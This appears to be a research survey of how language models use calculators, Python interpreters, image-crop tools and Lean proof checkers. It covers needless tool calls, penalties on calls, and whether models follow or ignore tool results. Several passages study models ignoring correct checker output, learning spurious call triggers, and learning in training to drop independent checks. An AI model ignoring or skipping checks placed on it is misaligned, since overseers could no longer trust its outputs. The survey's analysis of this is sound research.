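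A model can also keep calling a tool out of habit. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) gives an example about a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1 to 5 p.m. The model works out in text that the candle gets 8 centimetres shorter, then runs a Python program to multiply 4 by 2.

### Calls on problems the model already solves

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured how common such calls are. They had each of 16 models attempt every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least half of its attempts succeeded, and as complex otherwise. The models then tried the problems again with an optional Python interpreter. The table shows the averages for simple problems from GSM8K.

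| Models | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six used through online services, such as GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning with an interpreter | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 |

All three groups made calls on problems they could mostly solve alone, and made only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls on complex problems.

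The extra context that calls create can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though Zeng and colleagues blame it for the loss. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem, so at most a tenth of its attempts contained one, yet its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. To cause that drop alone, calls would have had to spoil more than 40% of the attempts that contained them. Merely describing the tool in the prompt probably also lowered accuracy, as it did in Ma and colleagues' vision models.

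Some of the scores also look wrong. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the 50% mark on only 360 of the 1,319 problems, while the older and weaker Qwen2.5-7B reached it on 1,234. Haiku's answers may have been in a format that the marking program could not read, so the figures for individual commercial models may be unreliable.

The sorting creates a smaller bias. The attempts that put a problem in the simple group also supply its tool-free score, so a lucky run makes the later drop look larger. Zeng and colleagues largely avoided this bias in a second analysis, with 1,024 tool-free attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B did worse with the interpreter on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without it, yet it still averaged 2.2 calls on those it solved more than 90% of the time. The interpreter helped most on problems with a tool-free success rate of 20% to 40%. Below 20%, Qwen3-8B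 and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call at all, so the calls were poorly matched to the problems that could benefit from them.

### Why rewarding right answers doesn't remove needless calls

Zeng and colleagues also followed ReTool's recipe, which rewards only the final answer. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights increased its tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per AIME problem.

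The 65% figure is reported as a rise in calls during training, but it matches the difference between the 1.42 and 0.86 calls in the table above, which come from different models. Nearly all of that difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per simple problem. The other three models trained with an interpreter averaged 0.87. The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 calls is better evidence that training increases calls, although some of the extra calls may have been useful because AIME problems are hard.

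The next table shows accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. For the rows marked "charge", the researchers continued training with a small penalty for each call.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, answer reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, charge | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
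| 32B, original | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, answer reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, charge | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

When the models were rewarded only for their answers, most of their calls were unnecessary, since penalizing calls removed more than half of them with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the smaller model, which lost 4 points on the 2024 AIME. Even without the penalty, the larger model seemed to select sensibly, making fewer calls on easy problems and more on hard ones.

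A model should make a call, according to Zeng and colleagues' analysis, when

chance of success with the call − chance of success without it > price of the call ÷ reward for a right answer

If calls carry no penalty, the right-hand side is zero, and a call that raises the chance of success from 99.0% to 99.1% is worth making. If a call doesn't change the chance of success, the expected reward is the same with or without it, so a habit from earlier fine-tuning can continue indefinitely.

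Training also loses chances to correct the habit of calling tools as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. In Xu and Wang's Countdown experiment, the number of puzzles on which nearly all 16 attempts were right rose during training. Training may also have no attempts without a call to compare against. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When Not to Act* that models trained with tools seldom produce such attempts, so there is little evidence that a plain answer would have worked.

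A model can learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search engine and a Python interpreter and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They put a tag resembling a web-index number in front of every factual question. When they later put the same tag in front of GSM8K problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so scoring only the final answers would have missed the extra searches.

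Tags suggesting Python code had little effect on interpreter use. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had become good at the search task but made almost no progress in mathematics. So a model may need to learn to use a tool well before it picks up bad reasons for using it. In a further run, the researchers deducted 0.5 from the reward every time another language model judged a call unnecessary, and the tag's effect disappeared.

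### Charging for calls

A penalty per call changes the comparison between calling and not calling. Zeng and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 per call from right answers that did not use the fewest calls. A single penalized call then raises the expected reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 2 ÷ 1.95, or about 1.026. If the model succeeds 40% of the time without the call, the call has to bring this to just over 41%. If the model succeeds more than 97.5% of the time without it, no penalized call can raise the expected reward.

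A flat penalty on tool calls can also discourage useful ones. Fang and Sun cite an earlier method, OTC, that penalised calls equally on easy and hard problems. It halved the number of calls on the 2025 AIME but reduced accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Later methods therefore try to penalise calls mainly where the model can do without the tool. *LightSearcher* (2025), for instance, penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge.

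Chen and colleagues make 16 attempts at each problem and disable the tools in at least two of them, so that there is always a plain attempt to compare. A correct answer to a mathematics problem then earns

reward = d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, β sets the strength of the charge, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. If nearly every attempt fails, d is close to 1 and extra calls cost almost nothing. If every attempt succeeds, d is 0 and the charge applies in full.

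AdaTIR charges for calls only in correct attempts, and only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. With a limit of four calls, the first call costs 38% of the maximum charge and the second brings the total to 71%, so the charge is steepest for starting to use the tool at all. Fang and Sun calculate separate advantages for accuracy and for economy, then limit the second:

advantage = accuracy advantage + 0.9 × limited economy advantage

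The economy advantage is capped at 0.99 times the size of the accuracy advantage, plus 0.0001. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a right answer therefore normally keeps a positive advantage however many calls it contains. This avoids the problem that made Lin and Xu's bonus for early calls unstable. If all the attempts are right, the penalty for calls can change the advantage by only about 0.0001. Most of the pressure against calls must therefore come from problems that the model sometimes fails, and the model then makes fewer calls on easier problems too.

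AdaTIR's penalty on tool calls reduced their use on all three math benchmarks, and accuracy fell on only one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the penalty made 0.02 calls per problem, compared with 0.83 for the same model trained without it, and accuracy was 92.8% instead of 91.0%. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 while accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, a somewhat easier competition, calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02 and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

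Chen and colleagues got a very different result with the same Qwen2.5-7B. Their method reduced calls by 18% on average, but almost all of the drop was in web searches. Interpreter calls stayed at about one per problem, even on GSM8K. The number of calls left after training evidently depends heavily on how developers design the penalty for calls, so it is a poor measure of how much the model needs the tool.

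### Whether fewer calls mean absorption

Fang and Sun believe that AdaTIR teaches the model to do reasoning it previously left to the interpreter. Their main evidence is a test on the 2024 AIME in which every interpreter call was blocked. The model trained with AdaTIR scored 4.8 points higher than the one trained without the penalty on tool calls.

That is less than one and a half problems out of 30, though averaged over 16 attempts at each. The comparison model had also been trained with its calls answered. The prompt still said both models could write code, and a refused call only returned a message to continue without it. The comparison model may therefore have wasted attempts on calls that didn't help, as the Stanford students' Countdown model did. Fang and Sun also had no control trained without any tool, so they can't separate the effect of absorption from that of practice.

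Chen and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-7B already scored 90.2% on GSM8K without tools, so it had little left to learn from using them. A model that later scores 92.8% with almost no calls may have stopped making calls it never needed.

The errors also suggest that AdaTIR was holding back from tool calls. Fang and Sun sorted the failures of AdaTIR and a comparison model, leaving out problems that both failed. Errors from not using the tool when it was needed made up 32.8% of the comparison model's failures on GSM8K and 91.6% of AdaTIR's. On the AIME, the shares were 8.1% and 26.5%. If AdaTIR had fully learned to do the interpreter's work itself, skipping a call would not cause an error.

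One of these failures was on a problem about a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model had to count the starting sizes up to 2,024 that let the second player force a win. It worked through the first few sizes by hand, got some wrong, and concluded that the second player wins only from multiples of five. The second player also wins from sizes that leave a remainder of two when divided by five, and a program of a few lines would have found both groups.

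However, AdaTIR benefited from fewer distractions. On the AIME, the share of errors in which unexpected tool output misled the model fell from 57.7% to 38.2%. A model can therefore improve by making fewer calls, even if training has taught it no new arithmetic.

### Released models with and without tools

The experiments above mostly use small models. For the strongest ones, the best evidence is the scores that developers publish with and without tools.

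The Python interpreter's advantage has nearly disappeared on the AIME. Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives scores on the 2025 AIME of 92.77% without tools and 100% with Python. Three months later, Anthropic reported 99.79% without tools for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves at most 0.21 points for Python to add.

The AIME can't show how much of that change is due to better reasoning. Anthropic suspects that the problems or their answers were in the training data, which would raise the tool-free score without any improvement in calculation. Scores have also reached the test's ceiling, so even a very useful interpreter could add almost nothing. Scores on harder tests are approaching the maximum too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult maths problems. A model that reached 98% there without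 tools could gain at most 2 points from an interpreter.

For tests with room left, it helps to divide the tool gap by the share of questions that the model fails without tools. This gives the net share of failures that the tools repair:

share repaired = tool gap ÷ (100 − tool-free accuracy)

The table applies this to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. The scores are the developers' own. R&D World (2026) compiled them for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, the AI company Vellum for Opus 5 and the two Fable models, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* for DeepSeek.

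| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
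| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the gap between scores with and without tools shrank only because the newer model failed fewer questions without them. Tools fixed the same share of the remaining failures. In the Mythos and Fable lines, that share also fell, so tools became less useful for the questions that were left. It may be that no search or program can answer those questions, or that the answer key is wrong. The five highest scores with tools all lie between 63.6% and 65.0%, which could mean that this test has a practical ceiling well below 100%.

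These gaps also can't be credited to an exact checker, because with tools Opus 4.6 could search the web and open pages as well as run code. It could also compress its earlier work and continue for up to 3 million tokens. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, lists the same setup. The gaps therefore combine the effects of search, computation and extra tokens. Search probably accounts for much of them, because the exam covers so much specialised knowledge.

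Anthropic tested one tool separately, a program that crops images. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the gain from using the tool grew from 12.8 to 20.3 points on FigQA and from 3.0 to 8.9 on CharXiv, two tests of reading scientific figures and charts. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with images, it stayed at about 3 points. The newer model also scored higher without the tool on all three tests, so improvements in a model's weights need not make a tool less useful. These results are weak evidence about calculators, though, because a crop can supply detail that the model could not see in the full image.

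### What lasts for calculators, interpreters and search

Strong models no longer need a calculator for sums of ordinary length, and even Qwen2.5-7B could work with almost no tool calls on GSM8K without losing accuracy. For long numbers, a calculator still uses much less compute and is much more reliable.

Whether a model needs an interpreter depends on the length of the computation. The best models can do without one on the AIME, whose problems are designed for people working by hand, but Cheng and colleagues' smaller models still scored about 10 points higher with one. For a computation of millions of steps, an interpreter saves so many tokens that it is necessary in practice. Training can obscure this saving when it penalizes calls but does not directly penalize written working, because a model can then avoid a penalty of 0.05 by replacing one line of Python with thousands of tokens.

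Search meets a more lasting need, because it supplies facts the model lacks. When Fang and Sun applied their penalty for tool calls to a model with a search engine, searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. They stopped training early, after 200 steps, because such models tend to collapse later, so a longer run might have removed more searches. On harder factual questions, Chen and colleagues cut searches from 2.87 to 2.08 per question while the average score rose, which suggests that some searches were redundant but most were not. Larger models may memorise more facts and search less for those, but they will still have to look up events after their training.

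None of these training methods preserves a call whose only value is that the checker is independent of the model. If a call only confirms what the model has already worked out, a reward for right answers is the same with or without it, and a penalty on calls trains the model to drop it. The independent checks that last are ones that people run themselves. Corrêa and colleagues validated even the best models' plans, and mathematicians use proof checkers to certify results found by other means. A check that is meant to last should therefore run outside the model's control, because the model can learn in training to skip it.

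## Whether the model follows what the checker says

A model follows a checker when the checker's result determines its answer, so calling the checker is not enough. Suppose a model sends 127 × 82 to an interpreter, receives 10,414, and answers 10,314 because it had worked that out in text. It did not follow the interpreter. Now suppose the model had already settled on 10,414 and would have given that answer whatever the interpreter returned. Its trajectory looks perfect, but it did not follow the interpreter either.

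### Advice and vetoes

The software around the model determines whether the model can overrule a checker. The table shows three arrangements for the same multiplication.

| Arrangement | What happens to the interpreter's 10,414 | Can the system still answer 10,314? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It enters the context, and the model writes the answer | Yes |
| Binding result | The software gives it out as the answer | No |
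| Veto | The software blocks any answer that differs from it | No |

The last two rows assume that the interpreter received the right query.

In LLM-Modulo, the checker can reject the model's answer. In program-aided prompting, the interpreter's output is the final answer, so the model can't override it. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes the final answer itself, after the interpreter has returned its result. In the process Cheng and colleagues describe, a verifier scores that final answer, but no step compares it with what the interpreter returned.

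Training can still make the model more likely to follow its checker. If the interpreter's result is usually right when it disagrees with the model's own working during training, attempts that follow the result receive more reward, and the model learns to follow it. If the model often writes faulty programs, attempts that overrule the result may receive more reward, and the model may learn to overrule it. However strong the learned tendency becomes, it is part of the weights, and nothing outside the model prevents an exception. The checker's result is therefore only advice unless someone adds software that enforces it.

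Some prompts explicitly let the model reject the checker's result. The prompt for the SimpleTIR models describes the result of running code as only auxiliary and lets the model decide whether to accept it.

### An audit of ignored results

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, examined how mathematics models trained with an interpreter handle such disagreements. They used a language model to judge more than 32,000 attempts. The judge was given the question, the correct answer, a standard solution and the full response, and assessed whether the mathematics model's reasoning contradicted the code's output and, if so, which of the two the mathematics model had followed.

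Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict of this kind, and the model kept its own result in over half of the conflicts. In a separate count, the code had returned the right result in at least 15% of the wrong answers for each of four models on each of four test sets.

In one of them, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which is smallest when x² is 16 and then equals 17. The interpreter returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning. That is the squared distance from the origin to either point where the curve crosses the horizontal axis.

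The audit figures above cover only wrong answers, so they don't show that these models usually reject their tools' results. Suppose a model meets 100 conflicts, the interpreter is right in 80 of them, and the model follows it 75% of the time, whether or not the interpreter is right. The model then wrongly ignores 20 correct results and wrongly accepts 15 incorrect ones. Ignoring the interpreter accounts for 20 of its 35 wrong answers, or 57%, even though the model followed the interpreter in 75 of the 100 conflicts.

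The count of ignored results is more informative but also imperfect, because the judge is instructed to check only whether the code's result was correct. A model that relied on the result but miscopied it would count as having ignored it.

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the model's choice without retraining it. Their method works at the moment a result comes back:

1. The software pauses the model and looks at the code it has just written. For each token of the code, it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that point.
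2. It combines these into a confidence score, the geometric mean, which a few uncertain tokens can pull down sharply.
3. If the score is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning which states, in the first person, that it should believe the result. If the score is lower, the inserted sentence expresses doubt about the code and suggests rethinking.

Eight models each improved their average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Gains of this size are plausible, since a model that fails 40% of problems and ignores a correct result in 15% of those failures loses 6 points that way. But the gains were uneven across test sets, and about two-thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's came from a single set, where its score rose from 30.1% to 46.7%.

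Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers set the threshold so low that the model always received the sentence telling it to trust the result. It also fell when they set it so high that the model always received the sentence expressing doubt. A model that accepts every result therefore does worse than one that accepts results selectively. The inserted sentence is only advice, and the models sometimes ignored a correct result even after reading the sentence.

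A blunter approach is to train the model not to doubt the tool's results. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes models that receive a result from the interpreter and then redo the calculation without it. The researchers inserted a hint that Python's calculations need no doubting, removed solutions with such rechecking from the training data, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the rest. The hint is correct about Python's arithmetic, but a model that applies it too broadly may also stop questioning whether it wrote the right program.

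### Wrong results that models accept

Models also follow tools that are wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but corrupted results from three tools: a web search, a second language model and a code executor. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from every tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. The corrupted results often replaced answers that the models got right without tools.

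The model sometimes accepted the checker's result even though its written reasoning questioned that result or stated the correct answer. A sceptical remark in the trajectory is therefore not good evidence that the model will reject the result.

These findings are compatible with the audit. The mathematics models had usually worked out their own answer before they received the interpreter's result, whereas a model that searches the web often has little to compare the result with. The same model could therefore reject correct results from a calculator and still accept false ones from a search engine.

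How the software delivers a correct result can also affect whether the model uses it in its answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested language models that operate PHREEQC, a water-chemistry simulator, on 158 multiple-choice questions. The program's reports can exceed 840,000 characters, and many systems save such long outputs to a file and show the model only a short preview or a pointer to the file. The researchers reran all 11,007 of the models' simulator calls to see which had produced the correct value. When the report was saved to a file, the models computed the correct value about as often as when the report was placed directly in the context, but they answered with it less often.

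Researchers can find some of these failures by reading the record of an attempt. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a program that checks which tools the model called, with which inputs, and whether each value in the answer matches what the tools should have returned. This detects a model that reports a result without calling any tool, but not one that calls a tool and would have given the same answer without it, since the values match whether or not the model used the result. To detect that, researchers have to change the tool's result and see whether the answer changes.

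### Replacing what an image tool returns

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with six openly available models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. Whenever a model requested a crop, the software returned a piece of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The table shows accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Some models kept requesting crops until they reached the limit of 12 calls, which counted as a failure. For three models, the researchers therefore added a run in which the model had to answer when it reached the limit.

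| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes made about one call per question, but the calls did not improve its accuracy, which was the same with real crops, random crops or no tool. Thyme's result is much weaker evidence because it made only 0.1 calls per question, so random crops could affect few of its answers.

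The two Qwen3-VL models and Mini-o3 clearly did use the crops the tool returned. They often noticed that a crop was not what they had asked for and tried again, and Mini-o3's calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question. Even when forced to answer, all three did worse with random crops than with no tool. The irrelevant crops, or the long series of failed attempts, must have harmed their answers. The loss of useful evidence can't explain the drop, since the models answered more than 80% of the questions without any crops.

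Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops in three of the models. Before and after each call, they read off the model's lead, which is the probability it gave the correct option minus the probability it gave the strongest wrong one. They then compared the real crop with a random one:

visual evidence gain = change in lead with the real crop − change in lead with a random crop

DeepEyes's lead grew by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so almost all of the change came from making the call rather than from the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001.

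Using these measurements, the researchers sorted attempts on V* into groups. They labelled an attempt "calling without looking" if the model was almost certain of the correct option before its first call, or if no crop in the attempt had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01. This group made up 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, 58.6% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's. Most of the accuracy gain from tools came from a minority of attempts in which a crop was informative and the model stopped calling in good time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these attempts were 20.9% of the total and accounted for all of its 6.9-point gain.

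The label is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B. Crops were informative in only 24% of its attempts, yet when the researchers substituted random crops, 59% of its attempts reached the call limit. So in many attempts where a correct crop added nothing, a wrong one still disrupted the model badly. A result that confirms what the model already believes does not change its answer, even if the model would have reacted to a contradiction. For the same reason, agreement between a model and its calculator is weak evidence that the model follows the calculator.

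Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, ran a similar test on V*. They masked the returned image, replaced it with noise or a random crop, or removed it, and counted how often the model's behaviour changed.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 17–40% | 1–4% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 8–10% |

CodeV is the researchers' own model. Its training rewarded right answers and, to a lesser extent, crops that another model judged relevant to the question. It reacted to a spoiled image in most cases but usually reached the same answer another way, for example by reasoning in text. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that ignored the result, like DeepEyes, or from one that recognized the result was useless and answered without it.

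Both groups suspect that these habits come from rewarding only the final answer, because a model that uses a crop and a model that ignores it earn the same reward if both are right. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and leave the training experiments that could test it to future work. Hou and colleagues have some evidence for it from training versions of their model from the same starting point with different rewards. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model drifted toward reasoning in text alone. When they added a reward for relevant crops, it both answered correctly and looked at the right part of the image on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes.

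### When the tool's result is the answer

A third experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model first writes an intermediate structure and then draws a conclusion from it by a fixed rule. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks six to eight statements as true or false, and the score is the sum of the points for those it marked true. The other tasks were checking claims, checking statements against a table, and predicting a program's output from a record of its steps.

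The researchers tested whether the conclusion really depended on the structure:

1. The model writes the structure and a conclusion, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows from the structure.
2. The researchers edit the structure, say by changing one "true" to "false", and give it back to the model with the original question.
3. The model writes a new conclusion, and the program checks whether it follows from the edited structure.

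They measure the gap between the share of cases that pass the first check and the share that pass both. Averaged over 12 models, this gap was between 18 and 24 percentage points on three of the four tasks and 7 points on the table task. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had a gap of 58 points on the program task. Its predictions agreed with its own record 74% of the time but passed both checks only 16% of the time. It could evidently work out the output from the program itself, so it did not need the record. If the edit had put a false value into the record, ignoring the record gave the program's true output. Ignoring the record is a problem for a person who wants to steer the model by editing its notes, but it is not bad reasoning.

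Telling the models to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth helped little and sometimes made things worse. Training them on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that did not, worked better but unevenly. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 29% in claim checking.

The researchers then moved the last step into a tool. The model had to pass the structure to a program, which applied the rule. In most combinations of eight models and four tasks, the gap fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, with gaps of 26 and 18 points.

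This doesn't contradict the image studies. The image models received a result and then wrote their own answer, so they could treat the result as advice. In this experiment, the program's result was the answer, so the model couldn't overrule it. The researchers also changed the tool's input, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the output. The low gap therefore means that models reliably copied an edited structure into a call, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the result.

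Moving the step into a tool relieved the model of a calculation it might get wrong, and it also meant the model no longer wrote the conclusion. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the first change, but they think the larger models had been actively bypassing the record on the program task. An experiment in which the program returned its result and the model then wrote the conclusion could separate the two effects. If the gap stayed near zero, the calculation had been the problem, and if it widened again, the models had been bypassing the record.

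### A correct calculation of the wrong number

Even a model that follows its checker completely can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues give an example from BeyondAIME. The problem is to count the different necklaces of 16 beads, each red or blue, in which no three neighbouring beads have the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if one can be rotated or flipped into the other.

The standard method, Burnside's lemma, goes through the 32 ways of rotating or flipping the necklace, counts the allowed colourings that each one leaves unchanged, and takes the average:

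number of necklaces = (total for rotations + total for flips) ÷ 32

Before Cheng and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-30B-Thinking applied this formula in text and got 2,420 ÷ 32 = 75.625. The number of necklaces has to be whole, so the working must contain a mistake. The model then made its only call to the interpreter. The program it wrote used the model's own assumptions as fixed formulas, including one that treated all 16 flips alike, instead of counting colourings. It also used integer division, which drops the fractional part, so the interpreter returned 75 and the model gave that as its answer.

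The correct answer is 88. The rotations contribute 2,272. Eight of the flips leave 42 colourings unchanged each, and the other eight leave 26 each, for a total of 544. The number of colourings is therefore (2,272 + 544) ÷ 32 = 88.

The interpreter evaluated the model's formulas exactly. But in tool-integrated reasoning the model writes the program, and the checker's exactness covers only the step from program to output. Errors can still enter when the model turns the problem into a program or the output into an answer. In this case the call even did harm, because the whole number removed the one visible sign that something was wrong.

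*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found a similar pattern more widely. Access to a code interpreter raised the tested models' accuracy by up to 19.3 points, and the remaining errors shifted from arithmetic toward faulty logic and wrong assumptions. The models also tended to give the interpreter's output instead of an argument, and their reasoning became less coherent as they made more calls.

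TRICE-30B, the model after training, used the same lemma but used the interpreter differently. Its first program tested every colouring of the necklace against the rule about neighbouring beads and found 2,206 that were allowed. Another counted the colourings that each kind of flip leaves unchanged. After getting 88 from the formula, the model sorted the 2,206 colourings directly into groups that match under rotation or flipping, and again found 88. This second count was a real check because it used the conditions of the problem and not the formula, so a mistake in the formula would have made the two counts differ.

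A binding result would have corrected the model that answered 18 when its interpreter returned 17, but it would have left the answer of 75 unchanged. Binding results can also lead to fewer correct answers overall than advisory ones. Suppose a model writes the right program for 80 problems out of 100. If the output is binding, the system gets those 80 right. If the model chooses the final answer, follows 76 of the 80 correct results and corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, the system gets 84 right. A veto would have stopped the answer of 75 only if someone other than the model had written the test, for example a program that lists the necklaces from the wording of the problem.

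## Models that call proof checkers

In mathematics, people can write the test before the model starts work by stating a theorem in a formal language. The model writes a proof in that language, and a proof checker determines whether the proof establishes the theorem. The model can't change the theorem, whereas a model that calls an interpreter chooses which program to run. Most research of this kind uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

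### What Lean checks

Here is a very small theorem with a faulty proof:

```
theorem both (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a ∧ a = b := by
  constructor
  · exact h
  · exact h
```

The first line introduces two whole numbers, a and b, gives the name h to the assumption that a = b, and sets the goal of proving that b = a and that a = b. The other lines are tactics, which are commands that work toward the goal. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact h` offers h as the proof of one half.

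If a model sends this proof to Lean, Lean accepts the last line but marks the third with an error. The error is a type mismatch, because h has type a = b and the goal has type b = a. (Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type.) Using this message, the model can change the third line to `exact h.symm`, which reverses the equation, and Lean then accepts the whole proof.

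Lean's feedback covers individual steps as well as the whole proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that every tactic Lean does not mark as an error is a valid step, even if the whole proof fails.

Some tactics are long, complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them. A tactic produces a detailed proof in elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, a correct kernel will reject it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also recommends exporting the detailed proof and running it through several checkers written by other people, because trusting a single piece of software is risky.

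### Training a model on Lean's error messages

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained two provers, language models that specialise in formal proofs, to revise their work after reading Lean's messages. Both had 7 billion weights, and neither could do this before. The researchers first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair failed proofs with the help of the error messages. They kept the repairs that Lean accepted, added some proofs that had been right the first time, and fine-tuned the provers on about 7,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then went like this:

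1. The model reads a theorem, reasons in text and writes a complete proof between two markers.
2. The software runs Lean on the proof. If Lean accepts it, the attempt succeeds.
3. If Lean rejects it, the software adds the error message to the context, and the model writes a revised proof.
4. The reward depends mainly on whether Lean accepts the proof, with a small extra reward for using the right format. The update compares 24 attempts at the same theorem and masks Lean's messages.

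The researchers trained only on theorems that the model had proved in one to four of eight tries, to avoid groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. They also trained a version of each prover with the same algorithm and reward but without any messages during the attempt, so Lean only scored the result.

The table shows the share of theorems that each model proved at least once in 32 attempts. The theorems come from the test part of MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems.

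| Starting model | Before training | Trained without messages | Trained with messages, first proof only | Trained with messages, one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 63.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% |

Models trained with Lean's error messages wrote no better first proofs than models trained without them, so there is no sign that they learned to check proofs themselves. They did better than the other models only when they read an error and tried again.

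Part of the 3.7-point gain from revision may come from having a second try. With one revision, 32 attempts can produce up to 64 proofs. The original Kimina-Prover improved from 63.1% to 67.2% when it had 128 attempts instead of 32, so doubling the number of proofs might account for about 2 of the 3.7 points. A control in which the model wrote a second proof without seeing the checker's message would settle this. For the stronger prover, the revision added only 1.2 points, or about three of the 244 theorems, and further revisions added nothing.

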